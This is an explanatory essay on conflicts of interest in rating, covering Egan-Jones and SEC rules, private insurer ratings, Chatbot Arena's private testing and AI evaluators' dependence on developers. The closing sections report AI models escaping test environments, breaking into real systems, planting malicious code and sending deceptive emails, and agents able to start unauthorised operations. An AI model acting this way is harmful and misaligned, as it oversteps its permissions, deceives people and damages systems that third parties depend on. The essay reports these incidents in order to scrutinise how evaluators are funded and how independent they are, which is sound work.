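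In November 2025 an insurance company asked Egan-Jones for an unusually large number of ratings by the end of the year, according to an agency statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Egan-Jones Criticizes SEC Over Client Concentration Limits* (2026). Egan-Jones projected that this client would supply more than 10% of its 2025 revenue, and the agency completed an application for an exemption in December.

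The SEC refused to exempt Egan-Jones from the rule on 23 March 2026. Unlike LACE and Realpoint, which received their exemptions as newly registered agencies, Egan-Jones had been subject to the rule since 2007 and had already settled charges of breaking it. Its business was also diverse, and its market had many potential clients.

Egan-Jones had described the request as "unusual" and unlikely to happen again. The SEC counted this against the request, reasoning that a rule that constrained the agency only once would not stop it from growing or finding new clients. The SEC's 2007 promise to consider exemptions for structured products did not apply, because the insurer was not acting as a sponsor of such securities and Egan-Jones was not registered to rate asset-backed securities.

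Egan-Jones criticised the decision. A client can threaten to cancel a single large order, which is a serious threat when the order is worth a large part of a year's revenue, although the agency has less future business to lose than with a client that returns every year. The SEC's caution was also reasonable because Egan-Jones had carried on once before when it saw a client approaching the limit.

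The SEC's last reason was that Egan-Jones specialises in private ratings, which it usually gives only to the client that ordered them. Outsiders can seldom compare these ratings or complain about them, and the SEC thought this could increase the risk that a client would influence the agency. Kroll and Morningstar, by contrast, had published their ratings of commercial mortgage securities, and those deals usually carried ratings from several agencies, particularly on the safer tranches. Outsiders could therefore compare the grades and complain, as investors did about S&P in 2011.

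As in the break-even example, smaller clients also gain influence when exposure is less likely. If private ratings are much harder to check, the SEC's argument also gives reason to worry about the agency's private clients that are well below the 10% limit.

### The application to rate more kinds of debt

On the day it refused the exemption, the SEC also questioned whether Egan-Jones should be allowed to rate government debt and asset-backed securities. Egan-Jones had lost its registration for both in January 2013, with the right to reapply after 18 months, and it reapplied in October 2025.

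Egan-Jones continued to rate some asset-backed and municipal securities while it was not registered to do so. The SEC found in 2022 that it had rated two of each in 2017 and 2018 without prominently disclosing this. In one case an analyst asked whether a bond was municipal, and her supervisor told her it was not, although the client's request had identified it as municipal in bold type.

Bloomberg Law's *SEC Questions Egan-Jones Over Bid to Again Rate Government Debt* (2026) reported that the SEC said the 2025 application and non-public information raised questions about whether Egan-Jones had the money and management "to consistently produce credit ratings with integrity". Alternative Credit Investor's *Egan-Jones defends resources after SEC questions ratings ability* (2026) reported that Egan defended the firm's resources in a letter. By June Egan-Jones had a new head of structured finance,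 Sylvain Raynes, who was publicly criticising rivals' ratings of mortgage- and asset-backed securities.

On 12 August 2026, the deadline for a decision, the SEC rejected the application. Egan-Jones (2026) replied that clients had asked it to seek the two registrations and that it expected to be able to address any concerns. It could still rate companies, banks and insurers, and insurance regulators still accepted its ratings. *Ratings* (Ivey, 2026) reported that Egan-Jones was still seeking approval to rate asset-backed securities a week later.

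Egan-Jones issued more than 3,200 private ratings in 2025 with about 25 analysts, according to Stenlund's *Kreditvärdering växer snabbt under boomen* (2026). That is about 128 per analyst, or one every two working days. Some ratings need much less work than others, so the average does not prove that the analysts were careless. Egan defended the private ratings business and compared his company to Tesla.

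### Why an insurer may want a high grade

Critics of issuer-pays often propose that investors pay for ratings instead, since they lose money when a rating is too high. Earlier research generally found that investor-paid ratings were more conservative. But an insurer has a reason to want a high rating on a bond it owns, because a better rating lets it hold less capital.

An insurer with a $100 million bond rated BBB must set aside about $1.5 million, according to The Royal Gazette's *Ratings understate private-credit investment risk, study finds*. At BB+, two notches lower, it would have to set aside more than twice as much. Rating a bond BBB when it should be BB+ therefore frees over $1.5 million, which the insurer can pay to its owners or use to expand.

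The insurer also keeps the higher interest that a risky bond pays. It can judge the risk itself and does not need an accurate rating to value the bond. If its bonds default, its owners lose money, and policyholders may too if the losses are large enough. Policyholders have no say in who rates the bonds.

Drexler and Polacek (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, found in *Market Knows Best* that insurers acted on this incentive. They studied a change in capital rules that regulators proposed in 2017 and put into effect at the end of 2021. The old rules sorted bonds into six groups and required the same capital for every grade from AAA to A−. The new rules used 20 groups, so a one-notch difference in rating changed the required capital much more often. Insurers that faced larger increases in required capital turned to private ratings more than other insurers did. If insurers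 used private ratings only to keep borrowers' information confidential, the two groups of insurers should have behaved alike.

Under the old rules, which still applied in 2019, the step from BBB+ to A− was one of the few that reduced the capital an insurer had to hold. That might help explain why Client A cared so much about one notch, but the SEC did not say whether an insurer owned the debt.

### The Columbia study

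In June 2026 news outlets reported that private ratings were understating risk, citing *Rating Without Market Discipline*, a working paper by Xuelin Li, Sangmin Oh and Giacomo Ricciardi of Columbia Business School. The paper uses US life insurers' yearly filings, which list their bonds and, since 2018, identify those with private ratings. Institutional Investor reported that the value of these privately rated bonds rose from $46 billion in 2018 to $481 billion in 2025, or from 1.5% to 12% of insurers' bond portfolios.

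Li, Oh and Ricciardi compared how often insurers recorded an "other-than-temporary impairment", a write-down for a loss that the insurer does not expect to be temporary, on privately and publicly rated bonds with the same grade for capital purposes. Insurers were about twice as likely to write down the privately rated bonds, yet agencies downgraded those bonds less often. The write-down rates were below 1%, in years when few borrowers were in trouble.

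The economists then converted this difference into rating notches. Lower-rated public bonds suffer more write-downs, so they matched each private grade to the public grade with the same write-down rate. The gap was roughly two to three notches. A private BBB was about as risky as a public BB+ or BB, both below investment grade. If private ratings matched the bonds' performance, insurers would need about $4.5 billion more capital.

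They also found that when a bond moved from a grade set by the regulators' own staff to a private one, the grade rose more than four times as often as it fell. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state regulators set common standards, had found something similar in an earlier study of 109 securities. Private grades were on average 2.74 notches higher than those set by NAIC staff, 3.01 notches higher at small agencies and 1.9 at large ones, according to The DESK's *Rules & Ratings*. The NAIC withdrew the study after the industry objected and had not published a new version by June 2026.

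These comparisons exaggerate the average difference if insurers switched mainly when they expected a better rating. The write-down evidence is less vulnerable to this problem because it measures what happened to the bonds afterwards.

### What the agencies replied

Egan-Jones declined to comment on the Columbia study. Morningstar said the study contained "egregious errors and assumptions", according to The Royal Gazette. Morningstar and Kroll both said they used the same standards for private and public ratings.

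In a reply published by Kroll, Cox, Giacone and Halverstadt (2026) objected that a write-down is not a default, and that Li, Oh and Ricciardi counted a loss of one dollar the same as a loss of millions. They were right that this makes the estimate in notches imprecise. But the study used the same measure for both groups, so this measure would produce a false difference only if insurers were quicker to write down privately rated bonds, or if the losses on those bonds were typically smaller.

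Cox and colleagues also noted that the data did not identify the agency behind each rating. This is a serious limitation because most of insurers' private ratings come from Egan-Jones, Kroll and Morningstar, and one lenient agency could account for much of the difference. The study therefore cannot show that Egan-Jones's ratings were too high. It also does not test client concentration directly, which would require checking whether insurers that bought more ratings got better ones.

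The study also compared the education and experience of analysts across agencies, and suggested that those most active in private ratings might be less able to judge risk. Kroll replied that these were poor measures of skill, and that the big agencies had plenty of experienced analysts before the 2008 crisis.

Cox and colleagues' strongest argument was that the problem was small. Li, Oh and Ricciardi had estimated the missing capital by assuming that every private rating was two notches too high. Cox and colleagues replied that the evidence was strongest for bonds below investment grade, which made up only about 10% of the privately rated total. They added that even under the two-notch assumption, the extra capital came to about 0.5% of what the industry already had. Accounting for it would lower insurers' capital from 868% of a regulatory benchmark to 830%.

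These figures suggest that a general crisis among insurers is unlikely, but they are averages. Some insurers owned by investment firms hold more than 20% of their rated debt in privately rated securities, compared with 12% for the industry, and would need proportionately more capital. A recession could also cause far larger losses than the calm years in the data.

### A second test, using defaults

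In September 2026 Drexler and Polacek published estimates based on defaults, which address some of Kroll's objections. They studied about 86,000 securities that life insurers bought from 2020 to 2025, roughly 10,000 of which had private ratings. They counted a bond as defaulted when an insurer reported it in the lowest regulatory category, which covers debt in or near default.

Bonds with private ratings were 0.5 percentage points more likely to default than bonds with the same public rating, a difference of about one notch. Among safer bonds the gap was 1.3 points, or about three notches. The raw default rates show the same pattern.

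| Default rate per year | Private rating | Public rating |
|---|---|---|
| Investment grade | 0.43% | 0.09% |
| Below investment grade | 0.80% | 0.87% |

This is the opposite of the pattern Cox and colleagues described in the Columbia results, where the strongest evidence came from bonds below investment grade. It weakens their argument that there is little reason to doubt the investment-grade ratings. The disagreement between the two studies also makes any single figure for the whole market unreliable. Only 64 privately rated securities defaulted in the Chicago data, so a few more or fewer defaults could noticeably change the result.

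Insurers demanded 1.26 percentage points more interest on privately rated bonds than on comparable publicly rated ones. Once Drexler and Polacek controlled for this extra yield, a private rating no longer predicted defaults. The insurers had evidently recognised the risk and charged for it. During the mortgage boom, investors also demanded higher yields from large issuers, but the extra yield did not fully reflect the later price falls.

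Some of the extra interest compensated investors for holding bonds that are hard to sell. A seller of an entire privately rated issue had to offer buyers about half a percentage point more yield than the seller of a comparable public one. Ratings are supposed to measure default risk, not how easily a bond trades, so attributing the whole yield difference to rating inflation would overstate that inflation.

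If insurers understand the risk, it is regulators who need more information. Since 2022 insurers have had to give the NAIC a report explaining each private rating. Since 2024 a bond without this report has been treated as CCC, which requires the insurer to hold capital equal to 23.8% of the bond's value. State regulators also approved a power to challenge ratings that seem unreasonable. It was due to begin in January 2026, but they delayed it, according to KBRA's *Private Credit*. The NAIC is also developing a procedure for testing agencies' ratings, under which it might stop accepting ratings from an agency with persistent problems.

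## Chatbot Arena and the largest AI developers

Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks AI models by letting the public compare their answers. It began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, was later renamed LMArena, and is now a company called Arena. Its main ranking measures how well models please users, not how safe they are. The site is still a useful comparison with credit ratings because a few large developers supply many of the models that attract its users, and researchers have measured how those developers fared there.

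A user types a question and receives answers from two unnamed models. The user votes for the better answer or declares a tie, and the site then reveals the names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the names appear count towards the ranking.

The organisers turn the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method similar to the one behind chess ratings. It gives each AI model a strength, and the chance that A beats B is:

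A's strength ÷ (A's strength + B's strength)

The method can compare two models through shared opponents, even if the two never meet directly. On the scale used in chess, a model with a 50-point lead should win about 57% of its comparisons, and one with a 100-point lead about 64%.

Small leads in Chatbot Arena scores matter commercially. Willison (2025) remarked in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that investors were using these scores to judge billions of dollars of investment.

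### Meta's 27 private versions

Developers can test unreleased models on Chatbot Arena under code names. Users vote on them as usual, but only the developer learns the score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, April 2025) reported that a few large developers had used this arrangement to test many versions of a model and publish only the best result.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" combined records of about 2 million comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. To count the model versions that developers tested privately, it used about 5,800 comparisons collected from Chatbot Arena in early 2025, including the models' answers about their own identity. It traced 27 private versions to Meta, all in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and 10 to Google. Meta had another 16 on a separate ranking for models that interpret images. The start-up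 Reka had one private version, and academic laboratories had none.

Many of these researchers worked for Cohere, a developer whose models appear in the ranking, so they had a stake in the outcome. They disclosed this and said they began the study after one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in too few comparisons. The count of 27 has held up, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* still included it when they presented the work at the NeurIPS conference later that year.

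Meta's public entry, a version of Llama 4 that ranked near the top, caused a separate dispute because Meta had customised it to appeal to human voters. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, LMArena said Meta should have made the customisation clearer and that LMArena was changing its own rules as a result.

Large developers also received more of the data that users generate. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's models received 20.4% of it and Google's 19.2%, while 83 models whose weights anyone can download together received 29.7%. This was partly because the site showed some models far more often than others. A single model from Google or OpenAI took part in as many as 34% of a day's comparisons, while Reka's models never exceeded 3.3%.

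A developer can use these conversations to train its next model. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model that differed only in how much Arena data they used, and compared each with one of Meta's models on 500 questions from the site. The copy with no Arena data won 23.5% of the time, the copy with 30% Arena data won 42.7%, and the copy with 70% won 49.9%. Scores on a general knowledge test fell slightly, which suggests that the Arena data made the models better at Arena's questions but not better overall.

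### Why the best of many honest scores is too high

A developer that publishes the best of several scores will look better than it is even if the rater measures every version honestly. Suppose a developer submits two identical copies of a model whose true score is 1200. Voting involves some luck, so each copy is equally likely to score 10 points too high or 10 too low. The developer has to publish 1190 only if both copies are unlucky, which happens a quarter of the time. On average it publishes:

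(0.75 × 1210) + (0.25 × 1190) = 1205

A rival that submits an equally good model once will score 1200 on average. The rater favours neither developer, and the five extra points come entirely from being able to hide the worse score.

Real errors vary in size. The table shows how many points a developer gains on average by publishing the best score from a number of equally good versions, if the errors follow a bell curve.

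| Versions tested | Gain if the typical error is 5 points | Gain if the typical error is 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 5 | 6 | 12 |
| 10 | 8 | 15 |
| 27 | 10 | 20 |
| 50 | 11 | 22 |

The typical error here is the standard deviation, so about two-thirds of scores fall within that distance of the true score. The error shrinks as votes accumulate. Most of the advantage of having 27 versions comes from the first few, so a limit of ten would remove only about a quarter of it.

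Singh and colleagues tried this on Chatbot Arena itself. They submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling the organisers. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 20 points either way, roughly matching the last column of the table.

Versions are rarely identical, and picking a better one is legitimate. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, a gap that could reflect a real difference, luck or both. A single round of votes is not enough to tell which, so a developer with many versions can overtake a rival whose models are better on average.

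### What the organisers replied

Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of LMArena, told TechCrunch that the study was full of "inaccuracies" and "questionable analysis". LMArena set out its objections in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*.

LMArena was right to dispute the most alarming estimate of the gain from private testing. Singh and colleagues had simulated that gain, and their summary put it at about 100 points for ten versions, but elsewhere in the paper they give about 50 points for 20 versions. The gain depends on how much the scores are assumed to vary, and LMArena said the researchers had chosen that figure arbitrarily. LMArena's own estimate was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the table's figure for a typical error of 5 points.

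LMArena also said the two identical copies had scored within each other's margin of error, so their scores did not really differ. That is true, but it does not answer the criticism, because a developer exploits random error by testing many versions and publishing only the best.

A better defence is that new votes reduce the advantage. If a model gains 20 points by luck in private testing and then receives the same number of votes after release, its combined score is only about 10 points too high. With nine times as many votes after release as in testing, the excess falls to about 2 points. But the first few days may matter most for publicity. In November 2024 a Google model took first place, OpenAI overtook it six days later, and Google retook the lead with another model the next day.

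The two sides disagreed less about the data than they seemed to. LMArena objected to a claim that open models had only 8.8% and gave its own figure of 40.9%. Singh and colleagues published figures of 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for those with downloadable weights, which add up to 38.6%. LMArena also objected that the training experiment had used an AI judge and a fixed set of questions, with no human votes. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that Arena data help, but weak evidence of how much they would raise a model's public score.

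The dispute over equal treatment is harder to settle. LMArena said any developer could submit as many private versions as the site had room for, and that it had published its rules on unreleased models in March 2024. It had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. But it also promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that everyone could test several versions, which implies the existing policy did not. Cohere's researchers say they learned of the practice only in conversations with the organisers, after complaining about how rarely their model appeared.

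### The rules since then

The organisers added the promised sentence, and since June 2025 they have kept a public list of models retired from comparisons. Singh and colleagues had found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost disappeared from the site, while the organisers listed only 47 as retired.

The current rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, account for luck by marking a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the model after its release. If the score appears before the release, the developer must confirm in writing that the public model will be identical to the one tested. This requirement addresses Meta's release of a Llama 4 model that differed from the one it had tested.

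Arena did not adopt the two strongest recommendations from Singh and colleagues, which were to publish every private score permanently and to set a public limit on private versions, such as three at a time. Arena still sends those scores only to the developer, which can withdraw an unreleased model at any point, and it states no limit on private versions beyond the capacity of its system.

Outsiders may also find the ranking harder to check. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, as amended in 2025, promised the release of all the votes behind the public ranking from July of that year. The 30 April version of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) does not repeat that promise and refers only to "a fraction of the data".

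### From grants to payments by developers

Chatbot Arena was still a research project when Meta tested its 27 versions. *LMArena lands $1.7B valuation four months after launching its product* reports that grants and donations originally funded the project. In April 2025, the month the study appeared, the organisers announced that they were forming a company. LMArena promised that its ranking would "never be biased towards (or against) any provider". It had not settled on a business model, but expected AI companies to want its evaluations.

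In September 2025 LMArena began selling detailed evaluations to AI developers and other businesses. It promised to use the same methods for every public model "regardless of any commercial interest". Pulse 2.0's *LMArena* reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI were among the companies using its evaluations, and that sales had reached a rate of $30 million a year by December. Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that the rate was $100 million by June 2026.

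Arena's customers pay according to how much testing they do, which analysts at Sacra note makes revenue less predictable than subscriptions. This pricing also gives a large developer an easy way to apply pressure, since it can cut its spending without cancelling a contract. At annual revenue of $100 million, a customer spending $10 million a year would reach the ten percent limit for rating agencies. Arena is not subject to such a rule, and its announcements of the paid service and its January 2026 funding do not break revenue down by customer.

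In a March 2026 TechCrunch podcast, *The PhD students who became the judges of the AI industry*, the host and two founders discussed whether taking money from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic was a conflict of interest. The money seems to be payment for services rather than investment, because the investors that LMArena named in 2025 were mainly venture capital firms and the University of California's investment office, and it named much the same group in January 2026.

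Arena raised another $200 million in October 2026, at a valuation of $3.1 billion. IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026) reports that Arena said the world needed a neutral third party to check whether AI is safe in actual use, and that it was starting to take on that role. Arena also introduced a ranking of how often models do things users did not ask for, misattribute statements or falsely claim to have finished a task. Several OpenAI models were near the top of the first version, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth. Arena is therefore beginning to grade its customers' models on conduct as well as popularity.

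### Favours, or rules that suited large developers?

Banks paid rating agencies to grade their mortgage securities, whereas in early 2025 the exchange on Chatbot Arena was mostly in kind. Developers supplied the models that made the site worth visiting, and in return they got publicity, private scores and conversations they could learn from. A developer could have withdrawn its models much as an issuer can withdraw its fees, and a ranking without OpenAI or Google would have interested few people. There is no evidence that any developer threatened to withdraw.

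Users decided which model won each comparison, so the organisers could not directly give a large developer a better score. But they controlled how many versions a developer could test, how often each model appeared and when it was retired.

Private testing looks more like a loose rule than a favour to particular developers. It resembles rating shopping, except that a developer can return to the same rater repeatedly. Large developers gain more because they have more versions to submit. If LMArena's figures are right, OpenAI had three to five private tests while Cohere had nine in the same period, so the number did not simply follow a developer's size or importance to the site. But a rule that only some developers know about still favours those developers, even if the organisers would have approved anyone who asked.

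Favouritism is more plausible in how often each model was shown, because the organisers decided that themselves. LMArena says it shows the best models more often because users prefer them, and the largest developers tend to have the best models. Singh and colleagues' totals cannot rule this out, so they do not prove favouritism, just as the bigger AAA slices of large mortgage issuers do not. A fairer test would compare how often the site showed similarly scored models from large and small developers.

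The study's data end in April 2025, five months before Arena began selling evaluations, so they show what large developers could gain when they were not known to be paying customers. Researchers could now repeat the comparison of similarly ranked models before and after each developer became a customer, but only if Arena disclosed who its customers are and when they started paying.

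## AI evaluators with a handful of developers as clients

Arena mostly measures what users like. Other organisations, known as AI evaluators, test whether models can carry out cyberattacks, deceive the people overseeing them or act without permission. Few companies build the most capable models, so evaluators of these models have only a handful of possible clients. Some evaluators charge these frontier developers. Others refuse payment but still need a developer's consent to test a model before its release.

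### Fees, donations and free tokens

METR, a US nonprofit, studies whether developers could lose control of their AI agents. It relies mainly on donations and has not accepted funding from AI companies, though it earns a small part of its income by advising the EU's AI Office. Developers do give it "significant free tokens", meaning free use of their models (developers charge by the token, a short piece of text). METR names many of its donors but does not say how much each gave or what the tokens are worth. METR's *Updates* reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, which should make it easier to do without the free tokens.

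METR has also become stricter about donations. In *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, its founder, Barnes, said that METR was open to gifts from individual employees of AI companies if the donors were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. It now refuses all donations made or directed by employees of frontier developers.

Apollo Research tests AI models for scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developer's intentions. It was a nonprofit project until January 2026, when it became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Apollo said demand for its research and evaluations was growing too fast for a nonprofit to serve (Apollo Research, 2026). This implies that developers pay for at least some of the work, but Apollo named no paying customers and disclosed no revenue in the announcement.

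Investors have also funded a separate Apollo team that builds tools for monitoring AI agents. Sales of these tools could make Apollo less dependent on evaluation fees, but it plans to sell first to companies at the frontier of building or using agents, and some of these may be developers it tests. As a safeguard, Apollo reserved one of its three board seats for a director independent of the company and its funders, and will reserve a second once the board grows to six. These directors may put the mission ahead of other considerations, but the rest of the board can outvote them.

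Irregular, an Israeli company formerly called Pattern Labs, tests AI models' hacking abilities. CTech's *Secret AI startup Irregular surfaces with $80M to test artificial intelligence limits* reported that it had contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic and government clients. A September 2026 Globes newspaper article, reposted by Simplify, listed Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Google as customers. Irregular's *Introducing Frontier AI Security* mentions "millions in annual revenue" but does not break this down by customer. If the total were $5 million, a customer paying $500,000 would reach the ten percent limit for US rating agencies.

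Taxpayers fund the UK's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart in the Commerce Department. Both test models with developers' cooperation. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says the company was among the first to sign voluntary agreements for such work.

| Evaluator | Main income | What developers provide | Developers' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Donations | Access and free tokens | No fees; value of tokens not stated |
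| Apollo Research | Sales, investors, some philanthropy | Access and, it seems, fees | Not stated |
| Irregular | Sales, investors | Access and fees | Not stated |
| UK and US institutes | Public money | Access | No fees |

### When a developer opens the door, and how far

If a developer drops METR, METR loses no fees, but it can no longer test that developer's unreleased models. The developer can also apply milder pressure by controlling when a test starts, how long it lasts and what the evaluator may see.

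Testing a model just before release may be too late to catch some problems. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI says it gave outside assessors early versions of its o3 model as well as the release candidates. But Apollo Research argued in September 2026 that testing the final version could not have caught some recent incidents, because they arose much earlier in development. In one, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo wants evaluators to have the same access as employees.

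An evaluator with little time can miss dangerous behaviour that is rare. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 200 attempts at a task. An evaluator with time for 100 attempts has a 39% chance of seeing it, while one with time for 1,000 has a 99% chance. A developer that allows less time will therefore tend to get a cleaner report, even from an honest evaluator. METR told readers that it had tested o3 "in a relatively short time" and with simple set-ups, and that more effort would probably have drawn out better performance, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*.

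Evaluators have since had more time for their work. In 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents. Later that year a METR employee and someone from Redwood Research, another research group, spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI. Both exercises uncovered new weaknesses, and METR published accounts of both exercises.

The depth of outside evaluation varies just as much. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes three kinds of outside work: independent tests of a model, reviews of OpenAI's own testing methods, and sessions where specialists try the model on real tasks. A review of methods can find faults in a developer's tests, but it may not show what different tests would have found. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of developers, leaves much of the choice to its members, saying they may bring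 in assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful results.

### METR's pilot with four companies

In February and March 2026, METR assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without their company's knowledge. The companies gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the raw text of the models' reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that such agents could plausibly have started small unauthorised operations, but could not have made them very hard to stop.

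The companies had no right to approve the public report, whereas some earlier agreements had required METR to submit reports for approval. They could still redact or anonymise their own confidential information, and METR noted these changes only where it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. They could also leave the pilot unannounced until they approved confidential information for the report, so a reader cannot tell from the list of four participants whether a fifth company started and dropped out. Private testing on Chatbot Arena similarly allowed a developer to hide its worse scores.

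METR openly acknowledged that its need for good working relationships with companies affected both the right to leave silently and how often it contested redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were neither solid enough nor very relevant. That can be good editing only if flattering claims have to meet the same standard. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

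This is direct evidence that the need for access influenced what an evaluator published, even though no developer paid it. METR offered the silent exit and the redactions to all four participants, so this is not evidence that it favored any of them.

### OpenAI's terms for embedded evaluators

In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements giving four evaluators, Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, access to some of its internal resources. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September that outside evaluators would have the same kind of access as employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but argued that they fell short of this promise. METR's first assessment, for example, covers a single large training run.

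Apollo is sending a team of six for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions.

Under a further condition, Apollo may publish what OpenAI's staff tell its team only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours but also lets it hold back a true statement that nobody else can verify. Apollo can still report that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain how this limits Apollo's conclusions, so a refusal is more visible than a silent exit from METR's pilot.

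### Confidentiality and the next invitation

Evaluators have good reason to keep secrets, because a leak could expose a developer's technology. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy. For unreleased models, only the researchers directly involved know which developer METR is working with and when the evaluation will happen, and they use code names. But this secrecy would also make it hard for outsiders to learn that a developer had shortened or cancelled a test.

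At Irregular, secrecy affected what the public learned about a failure. In May 2026, models taking its hacking tests broke into real computer systems. The models had been told they had no internet access, but the test machines were online. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Irregular informed Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google in late July, and that they then disclosed their incidents separately. Google disclosed last, in September.

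In early August a reporter asked Irregular whether the problem had affected clients other than Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Irregular replied that it was still investigating and could not give details (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). It later said it had by then already told the affected developers, presumably including Google. Irregular may have withheld details to protect a client, comply with a contract or limit its own embarrassment, since its test environment was at fault.

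That same week, the UK's AI Security Institute published an account unflattering to both itself and Anthropic. During one of the institute's tests, which gave the model internet access, Anthropic's Mythos 5 had planted malicious code in a real software project and sent deceptive emails to the project's developers. The institute did not leave the announcement to Anthropic, but one comparison cannot show that public funding made it more open.

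An evaluator may also worry that a developer will not invite it back. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticised the independence standard of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations, partly because it does not address this pressure. Bak-Coleman also objected that the standard's check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. These omissions matter because evaluators and developers recruit from the same pool of researchers. Barnes has said that METR must compete with developers for staff, and that developers' rising salaries limit its hiring.

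### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems for testing AI models. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, announced it in November 2024. OpenAI had paid for it, but under their agreement Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose this. Epoch asked before the announcement but received permission only shortly before 20 December, when OpenAI presented its o3 model.

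OpenAI advertised that o3 scored 25.2% on FrontierMath, against a previous best of 2.0%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch disclosed OpenAI's funding at the same time but did not say who owned the problems or could see the answers. More than 60 mathematicians had helped write the problems, and a January 2025 post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, complained that many contributors had not known of the connection.

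Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then disclosed that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them all. OpenAI had access to the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to 50 problems, which Epoch would withhold. Epoch could test any developer's model and publish the results, but it could not share the problems with anyone else without OpenAI's written permission. Epoch admitted that it should have been more open with contributors, since the agreement had allowed it to tell them that an AI company was the sponsor.

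None of this shows that OpenAI trained o3 on the answers. The 50 withheld solutions allow a weak check. A model that had learned the other 250 answers should do worse on the 50 problems whose solutions it had never seen, but for a model that solves about a quarter of the problems, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to 13 percentage points between the two groups.

OpenAI is still a client. Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists two more OpenAI projects connected with FrontierMath in 2026, along with work for Google DeepMind. Epoch now promises to disclose sponsorship and data access from the start and looks for full editorial independence when choosing partners. It does not say how much developers pay.

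### A ten percent cap with five developers

No rule like the US cap on the share of a rating agency's revenue that can come from one client applies to AI evaluators, and such a cap would be hard to meet. If each of five developers had to supply less than 10% of an evaluator's revenue, together they could supply less than half, and the evaluator would have to find the rest elsewhere. An evaluator funded only by equal fees from developers would need at least 11 clients, as a rating agency would. If Irregular were funded this way by its four reported developer customers, each would supply 25%.

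Unequal fees make it harder to keep every client below the 10% revenue cap. Suppose five developers pay an evaluator $10 million in total. If each pays $2 million, the evaluator needs more than $10 million from other sources. If one pays $5 million and the others pay $1.25 million each, the evaluator needs more than $40 million from other sources, because its total revenue must exceed $50 million.

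METR would meet a cap on any one developer's share of fees, since it takes no fees. But the cap would not count free tokens. If an evaluator received $20 million in donations and, from one developer, $3 million worth of tokens, that developer's share would count as zero, although the tokens are worth 13% of everything the evaluator receives. The cap would not cover access either. If one company had left METR's pilot, METR would have lost a quarter of its subjects but no revenue.

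Donations can be highly concentrated too. Epoch publishes the amounts of almost all its donations of $70,000 or more. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, has given about $48 million of the $50 million listed, or 96%. Epoch doesn't grade Coefficient Giving, so this conflict differs from that of a bank paying for its own rating. It becomes similar if a donor owns a stake in a developer. Bak-Coleman complains that the Evaluator Forum's standard lets donors keep such stakes undisclosed. Epoch itself invests some of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks.

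### Whether a developer can go without a test

Most outside testing still depends on developers' voluntary cooperation, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026).

The European Union comes closest to requiring outside evaluation. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, but does not require them to use outside evaluators. Developers that sign the EU's voluntary 2025 code of practice commit to independent outside evaluations, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find a qualified evaluator. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish how far they use outside evaluators, without requiring them to use any.

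In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. That same month, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for several weeks, and an October analysis in Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice. Developers may therefore find it harder to refuse a government tester than METR or Apollo, which have no such powers.

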